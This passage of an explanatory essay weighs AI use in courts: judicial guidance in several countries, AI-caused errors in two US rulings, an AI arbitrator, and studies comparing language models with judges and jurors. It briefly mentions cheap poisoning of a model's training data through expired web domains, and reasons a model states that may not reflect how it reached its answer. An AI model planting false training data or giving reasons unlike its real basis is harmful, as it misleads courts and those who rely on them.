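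| Translation | No specific rule in the guidance | Allowed, but someone must verify it | Allowed for unofficial or preliminary versions |
| Legal research | Not recommended, except as a reminder of familiar law | Allowed, with checks against the original sources | Allowed with a tool trained on reputable legal sources |
| Summaries | Useful, but judges must still read the documents | Allowed for legal sources after checking; no AI interpretation of facts | Allowed for evidence and the parties' arguments |
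| Drafting | No specific ban, but AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Barred, except to improve the language and structure of the judge's own draft | Allowed for routine administrative orders and for proofreading opinions |
| Weighing evidence | Judge only | Judge only | Not among the suggested uses |
| Sentencing | Within the judge's discretion | Barred | "Great caution" with any AI aid |
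| The ruling | Judge only | Judge only | Judge only |

The table's last row would look much the same with columns for Quebec and the Philippines. Quebec's courts adopted guidelines in September 2026 that let AI do some supporting tasks but not replace reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). In the Philippines, AI output may never be the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of a result, The Daily Tribune (2026) reported. The Philippine wording seems to allow a recommendation to influence the judge a little, so someone would have to work out how much it did. The same difficulty arose with the banks in the SCHUFA case.

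#### Transcripts and translations

The courts that mention transcription allow it, but they may be underestimating the risk. The English pilots began with uses the judiciary considered lower-risk, including transcription. But according to TechYes' *Ai judges arbitration*, Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen reviewed AI in American courts and put transcription and translation in the higher-risk group, along with legal analysis, while they considered a timeline of key events lower-risk.

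Their classification seems more accurate for the roofer, who could lose his appeal over a missing "not". As a safeguard, Gujarat requires someone to verify a transcript or translation before anyone relies on it in court.

#### Research

Although Gujarat is the strictest of the three on drafting, it is less restrictive about research than England and Wales. Gujarat's judges may use AI to find precedents and compile preliminary lists of cases, as long as they check every citation against the original and don't treat the tool as a substitute for a standard legal database. The guidance for England and Wales calls AI a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify.

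The English guidance accepts AI as a reminder of law that the judge would recognise as correct. Birss took that approach in 2023, when he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment and called it "jolly useful". He said he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's was acceptable. His test works well for a judge writing about her own specialty, but less well for one facing an unfamiliar question, who has the most to gain from research.

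Checking citations, as Gujarat requires, doesn't completely solve this problem either, because it catches invented cases but not relevant ones that the tool missed.

The English position may already be changing. In June 2026 the government announced a trial of AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, and Scottish Legal News reported that their tasks would include legal research. The trial needn't contradict the guidance if the assistants search a maintained legal database, because the guidance mostly concerns public chatbots. Approved tools must have web access disabled, so they couldn't search the open internet.

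#### Summaries

In England and Wales, a judge may use an AI summary but "must always read the underlying documents". Dixon and colleagues allow AI summaries of depositions, exhibits and briefs if a person verifies them, but don't say that the judge must read everything herself. Gujarat's ban on using AI to interpret facts may well rule out a summary of the roofer's medical file.

The English rule protects the roofer best if judges follow it, because the judge will read page 212 herself. She can still use the summary to find her way around the file or to refresh her memory a week later. But the rule is hard to enforce, because nobody else can tell whether she read page 212 or only the sentence that cites it.

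#### Drafting

The sharpest disagreement is about drafting. Gujarat bars AI drafting of any order or judgment but lets judges use AI to improve a draft's language and structure, as long as the legal reasoning remains the judge's own. Two researchers writing in Deccan Herald objected that such editing can change the substance.

They have a point. Suppose the judge writes, "The evidence does not show that he is unable to walk 50 metres on most days," and an editing tool shortens this to "The evidence shows that he can walk 50 metres on most days." The edit looks like an improvement in style, but it changes the meaning. The first sentence means that the roofer failed to prove his case, while the second is a positive finding about his health, which the agency could cite against him if he applied again.

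Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, including those on welfare benefits, is the closest real counterpart to the roofer's tribunal. Its code for non-judicial members closes this gap. According to the tribunal's *Australian perspective AI and judging*, these members may not use generative AI for guidance on the outcome, to produce any part of their reasons, or even to get feedback on reasons they have already written.

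England and Wales has no such ban. Judges there are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and may not let AI replace their reasoning, but neither rule specifies how much of the text software may write. A judge who dictates six reasons and asks for clear paragraphs has probably done the reasoning herself, while one who supplies only the result probably hasn't, though the roofer might find both rulings equally good.

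He might not learn that she used AI. English judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would require courts to be transparent about using generative AI in drafting, and the Philippine framework requires a court to disclose the tool, its purpose and the extent of its use. The Gujarat High Court's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration* requires assistants to tell the judge when they have used AI.

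### What counts as ancillary in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates the tools judges use rather than judges' conduct. Its high-risk list includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

Courts may use a high-risk system if they and its supplier meet the Act's duties, including those on human oversight. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges, but final decision-making must remain a human activity.

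The same recital excludes purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. Software that removes the roofer's name before the tribunal publishes its ruling would therefore not be high-risk, but a tool that summarises his medical file for the judge probably would be, because it helps her interpret the facts.

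Suppliers may also be able to rely on the Act's exemption for some tools that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. A supplier could describe its summariser as preparatory, but the summary that left out "on good days" was preparatory too, and it determined the outcome of the appeal. Transcription raises the same problem, because it is ancillary when used for a staff meeting but can affect the roofer's case when used for his evidence.

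### The law clerk test

Most American judges don't have time to consult four sets of rules before each task, so a simple test is attractive. Judge Samuel Thumma of the Arizona Court of Appeals, who co-wrote the guidelines with Dixon, gave one at an American Bar Association webinar: "If you wouldn't let a clerk do it, don't let AI do it." Law clerks are lawyers, often recent graduates, who research and draft for a judge. Thomson Reuters, which reported the webinar in *From bot to bench*, has a commercial interest in judges adopting AI, and one of the speakers ran product management for its legal research service.

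The test's main advantage is that judges have long experience deciding what to delegate to clerks. No judge would let a clerk hold the roofer's hearing alone and sign the ruling, so AI may not do so under this test either.

Bench memos are a harder case. A clerk prepares one before a hearing to set out the facts, the legal issues and each side's arguments, and some judges also want the clerk to recommend a result. In those chambers, Thumma's test wouldn't stop AI from writing a memo on the roofer's appeal that ends "recommend refusal".

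At the same webinar, Judge Robert Hilliard of Santa Rosa County Court in Florida offered a stricter version, saying AI should not be used for any task that requires judgment or discretion, weighing evidence or credibility, or applying law to facts. This would exclude an AI recommendation to refuse the roofer's appeal, because it applies the 50-metre rule to his medical evidence.

Justice Jerod Tufte of the North Dakota Supreme Court has Anthropic's model Claude write bench memos, but tells it never to recommend how to decide an appeal. He described the practice in *How Judges Can Use AI Without Losing Human Judgment*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode. Claude checks every citation in the briefs, checks every fact against the record, and adds cases that the parties missed. It may not cite an authority unless it has opened the full text.

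He first looks at the basic materials and reaches his own conclusion about the issue that decides the case, then compares it with Claude's view of which authorities are strongest and which side has the better argument. In an appeal with a single issue, naming the side with the better argument is very close to recommending a result. Forming his own view before reading Claude's therefore probably protects his judgment more than the ban on recommendations does.

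The law clerk test has two other weaknesses. First, it only rules tasks out. A judge who would trust a clerk with a task still has to find out whether AI does it well, because AI can make errors that clerks rarely make, such as inventing a case. Second, the test depends on local custom. Many American clerks draft opinions, while judges on the UK Supreme Court typically write their own, with an assistant providing research or a chronology. The test would therefore permit AI drafting in one court and forbid it in another, even if both used the same software.

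### What twelve UK judges thought

That description of the UK Supreme Court comes from *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025), a paper based on three one-hour focus groups with 12 judges: five from the Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from a county court. The judges broadly agreed that people should make the main decisions, but their views on other tasks depended a lot on the court they sat in.

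At a trial, finding the facts may require the judge to decide who is telling the truth, and the judges wouldn't delegate that. One who mostly did such work called it "the main part of our job". By the time a case reaches an appeal court, somebody else has usually settled the facts, and another judge found setting them out again "extremely tedious". A single rule for "describing the facts" would be too loose for the trial judge or too strict for the appeal judge.

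Participants were similarly divided over using AI to write judgments. Supreme Court judges choose their words with great care, and several saw the writing as part of the judging. But one participant complained that three quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, legislation and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write all of that, leaving the judge to add the decision. This could save many hours in a busy court, but software would also select which facts and arguments appear immediately before the judge's conclusion.

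The judges hoped for much more from AI summaries than they had seen in practice. One was certain that AI could save 10% of their time by producing a short summary of the papers with a suggested answer. Another had tried using Copilot to summarise a group of documents, found it "very bad at that", and wouldn't use it on anything unfamiliar. The suggested answer is also in tension with Birss's later statement. A suggestion doesn't determine the outcome, but it could replace the judge's own analysis if she read it first.

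Several judges had tested AI on law they knew well. One got invented citations and a summary of the right case that gave the opposite of the court's actual decision. The answer was plausible enough to mislead someone who didn't know the case. These tests predate the study's publication in June 2025, so they don't show how well today's tools would do.

Some judges were open to giving AI a larger role in sentencing than the rules allow. They thought it could analyse the background and precedents and recommend a sentence. One argued that human involvement did harm in most minor cases, because judges let their own preferences affect the result. Another struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison.

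They could most easily imagine AI deciding small claims. One thought a "cheap and cheerful" tool might do for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, in contrast to a decision about taking children into care. Another pointed out that people in England and Wales bring about 1.5 million small money claims a year, most of which never reach a judge. Without AI, many of those people may realistically get no decision at all.

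Only one of the twelve judges came from a county court, where ordinary small claims go, so the study is better evidence of what senior judges think about their own work than of what judges with hundreds of small cases would accept.

### Rulings that went wrong

Two US federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings in the summer of 2025 because of AI errors. In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Xavier Neals used ChatGPT on a securities case. The court issued the draft decision by mistake, then withdrew it, according to Particle News' *Judges Acknowledge AI-Driven Errors in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry*.

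In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools on 20 July. One of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, which Wingate later replaced. Between them, the two rulings misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and mentioned people who weren't in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

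Murph (2026) reports in *Guardrails First* that both judges said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review. The failure was therefore in releasing the orders without that review, and a more sceptical reviewer wouldn't have helped because nobody had carefully reviewed the drafts. On paper, each court had a level 5 system, in which nothing takes effect until a person approves it, but an unreviewed draft could still reach the public record.

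The judges' remedies only partly address that. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. A clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, so the printing requirement is an easy way to catch invented ones. The second reviewer would still have to notice a misquoted statute or a mention of someone who has nothing to do with the case. The printouts could also prevent an order from being released early, but only if the staff who publish orders refuse any that arrive without them.

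Neals introduced several levels of review and a written ban on clerks and interns drafting with AI. The review is probably more useful than the ban. His intern had already broken a chambers policy and the law school's rules, according to Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards*.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, also asked both judges to put the original orders back on the public record, as the committee reported in *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. If a court corrects a faulty ruling and removes the original from the record, other courts can't learn from the mistake.

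India's Supreme Court took a harsher view in February 2026, when it considered a trial court order that cited fake, AI-generated judgments. It declared that a decision based on such judgments "is not an error in the decision-making" and would amount to misconduct. Verifying each judgment in an official source before issuing the order would have exposed the fakes. Gujarat's policy, adopted a few weeks later, requires that check and rules out the use of AI as a defence.

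A court can make this mistake without using AI. In March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted, according to Saxena (2026) in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. A ban on AI in the judge's chambers wouldn't have prevented that.

These failures became public partly because they were easy to prove. A lawyer who can't find a cited case knows that something is wrong. The roofer's lawyer would have much more trouble proving that the judge had relied on a summary that left out "on good days", since every fact in the ruling would have a genuine source. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI omissions affect rulings.

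### An AI arbitrator that the parties choose

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers these cases, introduced an AI arbitrator. It opened the service to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

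The work goes in this order:

1. The parties submit their claims and documents.
2. The AI summarises each side's position, and the parties confirm or correct the summary.
3. The AI analyses the issues, evaluates the claims and drafts an award with reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award.

A person must approve the AI arbitrator's award before it takes effect, so the AI doesn't make the decision in the sense used here. But it weighs the documents, recommends a result and writes the reasons, and a Gujarat judge could not delegate any of those tasks to AI. The human arbitrator starts with a complete draft award and may find it easier to agree than to work through the documents.

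Limiting cases to documents removes some of the hardest work, since nobody has to judge a witness in person. But if a builder wrote in a diary that rain caused a delay, and the owner wrote in emails that missing workers caused it, someone still has to decide which account to believe.

Consent makes the biggest difference. Two companies arguing over an unpaid construction invoice can compare the AI service's cost and speed with an ordinary arbitrator's, and either can refuse to use it. They mostly need an answer so they can finish the building. Their consent would mean less if it came from a standard clause that one of them had signed years earlier without much thought.

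The roofer's consent would be weaker still. Suppose his tribunal offered an AI decision in three weeks or a human hearing in nine months. He has no income, so he might choose the AI even if he badly wanted to explain his bad days to a judge. The tribunal couldn't infer from his choice that he had no interest in a hearing.

The tribunal could still use the second step. If it sent the roofer the summary of his medical file before the judge read it, he might well notice that "can walk 50 metres" left out the words "on good days", because he knows his own condition better than any reviewer does. But he may not know that his appeal depends on the words "most days", so the tribunal would have to send him the rule as well.

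## Why judges and jurors should decide, and the case against

Court rules in several countries reserve rulings for human judges, but explaining why they should is harder. Some of the usual reasons, such as today's software inventing cases, would not apply to a better model, while others would apply even to software that never made a mistake. Jurors need to be considered separately because they do a different job from judges and don't have to explain their verdicts.

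Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, says fairness in a judge has six parts. A judge should get the law and the facts right, follow the law even when she dislikes the result, have no stake in the case, keep her sympathies out of it and decide within a reasonable time. She also needs a conscience, so that she notices when the legally correct result is unacceptable and looks for a lawful way to avoid it. Ehrlich, who argues appeals in California, thinks AI is arguably better equipped than people for all of these except conscience, which it lacks entirely.

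His high mark for accuracy depends on somebody checking the output, and he worries that the overloaded courts most tempted to use AI will have the least time to check it. He also admits that conscience conflicts with other items on the list, since a judge can't always both follow the law wherever it leads and avoid results she finds unacceptable. Much of the argument about AI judges is about whether a human judge's departures from the rules are a strength or a fault.

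### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

If the roofer loses his appeal, he can read the judge's reasons, and a higher court can reverse her if they are bad. Software can write reasons too, but Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its answer. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the university's law school, describes an April 2026 lecture in which he called this one of the main obstacles to replacing judges. If the software refused the roofer because of something in his address but gave another reason, a higher court that corrected the stated reason would leave the fault in place.

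Human judges are open to the same suspicion. Posner himself describes a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them. A judge who disbelieved the roofer because he resembled her brother-in-law wouldn't write that down. Katz and Zamir point out in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) that many rulings come with few reasons or none. Judges also don't always write the reasons they sign. One California appeal court sends the parties a draft opinion in every case before the hearing, and Ehrlich has heard its judges discuss the draft as though none of them had any part in it, probably because a staff lawyer wrote it.

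Reasons can be useful even if they don't perfectly record the judge's thinking. Writing them, and knowing that other people will read them, are supposed to make judges think harder and stay closer to the law. Later experiments by Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that requiring reasons had little effect on the decisions of three language models, in contrast to its effect on people. A legislature that requires reasons therefore seems to get a benefit from judges, beyond the written reasons, that it wouldn't get from those models.

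A judge also has to answer for her reasons. In a 1997 California case, Justice Anthony Kline refused in a dissent to follow a precedent of the state's supreme court because he thought it damaged the courts. The state's Commission on Judicial Performance started disciplinary proceedings against him. People can disagree about who was right, but they know who refused and why. A court with an AI judge could name an official to answer for it. That official could explain why the court bought the software, but probably not why the software rejected the roofer's account.

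Having someone answer for a decision matters less when anyone can check it. Nobody needs an official to defend a filing deadline that can be checked with a calendar. The roofer needs someone to answer for the ruling mainly because he has no other way to find out whether it was right, and some legal questions have no single right answer.

### Standards that leave a choice

Suppose the law gives the landlord with the broken boiler 14 days to repair it. This is a rule, and a court can apply it by counting the days. If the law instead gives him a "reasonable" time, this is a standard, and the court must decide how long a landlord *should* take. Housing records might help by showing that landlords typically take 20 days, but most landlords may be too slow, and more records wouldn't show whether they are.

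In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco tested whether language models use the word "reasonable" as people do. They asked roughly 250 people for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord gives before entering a tenant's home and the number of days the government can detain an immigrant before removal. They put the same questions to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each.

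The models' answers roughly matched the average human answer, which is impressive for such a vague word. But they varied much less than people's answers and tended to favour the government and corporations more. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and better-educated participants. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more research. Participants took less than seven minutes on average to complete the survey, so their answers are first impressions rather than what a judge or jury would conclude after hearing a case.

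Later models might no longer be biased towards corporations. A court could then use them to find out what people think is reasonable, but it would still have to decide whether people are right.

Some judges and scholars hope to use language models in a similar way to settle what legal texts mean. In one American appeal, a judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters think such evidence will leave less room for a judge's personal choices, but Pruss and Allen reject that claim in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) adds that anyone can put words on a page, and that supporters haven't yet explained what would make a model's words a legitimate act of legal interpretation. A legislature could supply some of that legitimacy by giving software authority by statute, as it does for judges,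 but it would then have to justify whichever view of "reasonable" the software applied.

A good reply to all of this is that judges needn't make the choice case by case. Parliament could replace "a reasonable time" with 14 days, and the tenant would know where she stood in November instead of finding out at the hearing. It is also hard to defend telling her that the law allowed either result and she happened to get a judge who favours landlords.

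Posner nevertheless wants a person to make the close calls. In his lecture he compared such a case to a coin toss and asked for a human to toss the coin, "so we can argue about it". His argument holds even if the person chooses no better than software. The tenant's lawyer can attack the judge's view of what is reasonable, other judges can reject it, and the standard can change as a result.

### Do models apply rules more rigidly than judges?

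Even a clear rule can produce a bad result, and judges often find ways to soften it. They read an ambiguous statute generously, or find a difference between the case and an awkward precedent. Several experiments have compared judges with language models in this behaviour.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Comparing the four versions of the case shows how much each factor affects the result.

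The defendant's portrayal influenced the judges, who were less bound by precedent than GPT-4o was. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy had no effect. Law students in the same experiment were closer to GPT-4o than to the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had Claude write and then lightly edited, reports that different prompts didn't help. When they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, its answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

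If the judges were evenly spread, only about eight saw each version, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But a much larger study had similar results. Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments on the tension between the legal rule and a just result, with about 50,000 decisions in total. People balanced the two. The models' decisions largely disregarded justice when the instructions were to follow the law, and disregarded the law when the instructions were to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made their decisions somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people's.

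So the models could respond to an unfair result, but they didn't weigh it against the rule. Their instructions determined which of the two counted. Whoever wrote an AI judge's prompt would therefore settle this conflict in advance for every case, while human judges resolve it case by case.

Posner thinks this rigidity may be a weakness. He pointed out that law students are rigid too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But his lecture also included evidence that could favour the software. In another experiment, judges who had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute gave inconsistent answers and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

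That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Students may be rigid because they lack experience, but experience may also have taught judges that they can usually get away with following their sympathies. In a piece quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, *The Washington Post* took the judges' behaviour to show either their fallibility or their superior wisdom, and perhaps the two are the same thing. The experiment measured whether sympathy changed the ruling, but not whether it should have.

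### The case against human judges

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the result of a bail hearing depends heavily on who conducts it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided there. Each magistrate chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying bail first, and a secured bond, which requires money. In cases matched for similarity, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

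The researchers also tried to describe each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions about matters such as the defendant's age and previous warrants. They allowed at most five levels of questions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the decisions they analysed. Most magistrates therefore seem to follow something like an algorithm, but each follows a different one.

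The 85% needs some care because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, and a chart that always answered "refuse" would match most of their decisions. Manchanda and colleagues allowed for this with a second measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, and some of their charts still scored above 90% on it.

A more serious problem is that the researchers first removed about 18% of the cases, because no good simple model could predict them. They examined 100 of these and found errors on forms, charges in other counties, and details missing from the database, such as how violent an assault was. Leaving out the form errors makes sense, but some of the other cases depended on what the magistrate heard at the hearing, so a study that excludes them can't show that hearings make little difference. The researchers don't want to replace magistrates, and they think defendants will always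 need a person to turn to when the data is wrong or their circumstances are unusual.

Other influences on judges are even harder to defend. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) cites a study in which a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. In another, Israeli parole boards ruled favourably about 65% of the time just after a food break and almost never just before the next one. Critics have questioned whether hunger explains this, since the cases may not have been heard in random order.

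Liu tested five models for two human biases. One is the tendency to think better of people because something bad has happened to them. The models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when a classmate broke her iPad in a story than when the iPad didn't break. In the human experiment used for comparison, the difference was 0.5 points.

The other bias is the halo effect, in which prestige affects unrelated judgments. For the same discrimination, people awarded employees 3 times as much compensation when the employer was prestigious, while the models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much. An expert witness's university also influenced the models less than it influenced people.

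This study was small, with about ten answers from each model per version of a story. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the employment case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, which casts doubt on the idea that software is always consistent.

A study of sentencing is more favourable to AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The paper uses that average as a stand-in for the correct sentence, which nobody knows, and concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

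A model can be closer to the average sentence than judges typically are and still be less accurate, though. Suppose three judges would impose 4, 6 and 11 years for the same crime, an average of 7, and a model always imposes 8. The model is 1 year from the average, while the judges are on average 2.7 years from it. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the model is off by 3 years and the judges are still off by an average of 2.7. The model's consistency would help a defendant who would otherwise get 11 years for a crime another judge would punish with 4, but 8 years would still be too long.

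The best argument for AI judges may be that they could reduce delay, which harms people even when the judge is excellent. If the roofer loses his home during nine months without income, winning his case won't necessarily get it back. Most small money claims in England and Wales never reach a judge, so we should compare software with having no hearing as well as with a careful human one.

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on a traffic ticket he was contesting mainly on principle, instead of waiting for his trial. He suggests that courts test AI judges in minor cases if everyone consents and the loser can appeal to a human judge.

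AI judges are only one way to reduce delay, however. A tribunal could also hire more people, or use AI to prepare files faster so that its existing judges could hear more appeals. The case for letting AI decide appeals is much stronger where neither would clear the backlog.

### Would people accept a machine's ruling?

A court system works partly because most losers accept the result. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks people won't accept a decision against them as readily from a machine as from a human. He made this argument in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026, according to the Scottish Legal News article *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He also thinks judging requires empathy and a moral and emotional response to people that analysis can't replace. He is happy for AI to help judges find their way through the documents in a complex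 fraud case, as long as courts are open about using it.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, thinks the public may come to accept AI decisions. People do get used to machines that make official decisions. Wimbledon, for example, replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, despite some complaints from players. But a tennis ball is either in or out, and people will probably accept a machine's decision about that more easily than its assessment of whether a witness is telling the truth.

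Surveys currently support Sumption more than Vos, though the evidence is thin. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) cites an experiment by Fine and colleagues in which the 1,800 participants significantly preferred judges who relied purely on their own expertise. In other research it cites, 70% of the public supported giving AI a supporting role, but only 2% had high trust in it for key decisions. The paper also gives a figure of 35% for trust in judicial decisions, which appears to measure confidence in the courts generally rather than in AI. That figure does suggest that the public doesn't have much trust in human judges either.

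Survey answers may not predict how people would react to losing a real case. Lat's proposal would allow a better test. A court could find people with minor cases who would accept either a human or an AI judge, randomly assign them to one or the other, and compare how many losers in each group appealed or refused to pay. If the court let everyone choose, the people who chose AI would probably be the ones who already trusted it.

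Even a clear result wouldn't settle who should decide, because people can accept an unfair ruling from a judge with a kind manner and reject a fair one from software. If only acceptance mattered, a court could have a human judge present the software's rulings as their own, but the openness Sumption wants would prevent that.

### One model in every court

Disagreement between judges can expose a mistake. Suppose a tribunal has 20 judges who decide 50 appeals each, and one of them wrongly thinks "most days" means at least three days a week. She may get some of her 50 appeals wrong, but lawyers can notice that the other judges rule differently and ask a higher court to correct her. If software with the same misreading decides all 1,000 appeals, lawyers have no differing rulings to compare.

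Using several suppliers might not help much. Patel and colleagues cite research in which different companies' models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. One likely reason is that developers train them on overlapping web text. An appeal court that checked the tribunal's rulings with a similar model might therefore repeat the mistake.

Software does have an advantage once somebody finds the error, because the supplier can correct it everywhere at once, while changing how 20 judges think is much harder. A tribunal could also have people decide a random sample of appeals without seeing the software's answers, then compare the two sets of decisions.

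But whoever can correct the model can also change how courts apply the law, without a vote or a published ruling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the company behind COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts, provides only limited documentation of how the score works. The supplier of an AI judge would have far more influence over people's lives than that company does.

Outsiders might be able to interfere too. A speaker on a Harvard Law School panel cited work by Google researchers on planting false information in a model's training data. This could cost as little as $60, spent on expired web domains to host the material.

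A court could address much of the objection about suppliers by owning its model, publishing how it works and controlling every update, though this would be expensive. Supplier power is therefore a strong argument against renting an AI judge, but a weaker argument against having an AI judge at all.

### What jurors add

The need for reasons and accountability is a stronger argument for human judges than for human jurors, because jurors usually give no reasons for a verdict and nobody disciplines them for it. The case for jurors depends instead on what a conviction does to someone and on who should have the power to impose it.

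Chakravarti argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that convicting someone should be difficult, emotionally as well as intellectually. Jurors take their doubts seriously because they know they might punish an innocent person. In her view, AI deals with the quantity of uncertainty, while jurors must also consider its quality. Some doubts call for more discussion, and others mean the evidence isn't good enough.

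A standard kind of puzzle in the philosophy of evidence illustrates the difference. Suppose a blurred video shows 100 prisoners in a yard. Ninety-eight of them attack a guard and two stand aside, but nobody can tell who is who. Prosecutors charge one prisoner and have no other evidence. He is 98% likely to be guilty, yet many people would refuse to convict him, because the evidence would be the same if he were one of the two who stood aside. A witness who recognised his face might leave them less than 98% sure but give them a better reason to convict.

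Reasonable doubt therefore seems to be more than a probability of guilt below some threshold. But a developer could also require an AI juror to have evidence about the individual defendant. So the puzzle is a good argument against convicting people on a probability alone, but it doesn't rule out every kind of AI juror.

Chakravarti also draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traced reasonable doubt to the Middle Ages, when Christian jurors feared judging and punishing because they thought those powers belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had acknowledged that hesitation by adopting the phrase "guilt beyond a reasonable doubt". American juries must be unanimous to convict, and Whitman suggested that this gave jurors "moral comfort" by dividing the responsibility among twelve people.

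The history supports her argument only up to a point. If the standard began partly as a way to ease jurors' consciences, it had a purpose besides making verdicts more accurate, and that purpose doesn't apply to software, which has no conscience. Requiring unanimity could also make each juror feel less responsible, because twelve people share the decision.

The state can't convict someone at a jury trial until twelve members of the public, most of whom have no career in the courts, all agree. Replacing jurors with software would remove that limit on the state even if the software never convicted an innocent person.

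Jurors can also refuse to convict a technically guilty defendant if they think a conviction would be unjust, a power called jury nullification. Courts don't tell jurors that they have this power, as Ehrlich explains, but they can't stop jurors from using it. Nullification has let communities protect people from harsh laws, but communities can also judge badly, as when all-white juries in the American South acquitted white defendants who had killed Black people.

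Software would be a poor substitute for that judgment at present. The models that Patel and colleagues tested gave more uniform answers than people did, and those answers were closer to some groups' views than to others'. Agreement on a verdict among twelve copies of one model would be much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve strangers.

AI tools have already served as jurors in simulations, including a mock trial in 2025. These simulations can compare the tools' verdicts with people's, but they can't test the moral weight that Chakravarti describes. A mock trial with human jurors couldn't fully test it either, because the verdict doesn't send anyone to prison.

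It is also hard to argue that jurors are essential, because the Netherlands has no juries. Professional judges there decide even murder cases, and few people would call all their verdicts illegitimate. Jurors have biases too. Liu cites research in which mock jurors usually gave attractive defendants more lenient sentences. Lay participation is probably one good way to make punishment legitimate, but not the only one. Still, in both Dutch and American trials, at least one person has to take responsibility for the conviction.

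### Which arguments would survive a perfect machine

If software never invented a case, overlooked a page or gave two answers to the same question, and its stated reasons were always the real ones, the objections about errors, the biases that Liu found, and explanations that don't match the decision would no longer apply. Neither would the objection that one model used in every court would repeat its errors in all of them.

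Rigidity is harder to classify. A better model might balance law and justice as people do, but "perfect" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how far a judge should depart from the rules.

Public acceptance of AI judges and the supplier's power over them don't depend mainly on accuracy. People may trust AI judges before the software is accurate enough to justify it, or keep rejecting them long after it is. A company that owned a perfectly accurate system could still change it.

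The arguments that survive apply where someone has to make a choice that no evidence settles, where the person affected has a claim to persuade somebody and hold them to account, or where the state wants to punish. They cover some decisions much better than others:

| Decision | Objections a better model would answer | Objections that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | The camera misread the number plate | Very few, unless the driver asks for mercy |
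| £500 claim over a used car | The software misread the contract | Someone must choose if the law asks what was "reasonable" |
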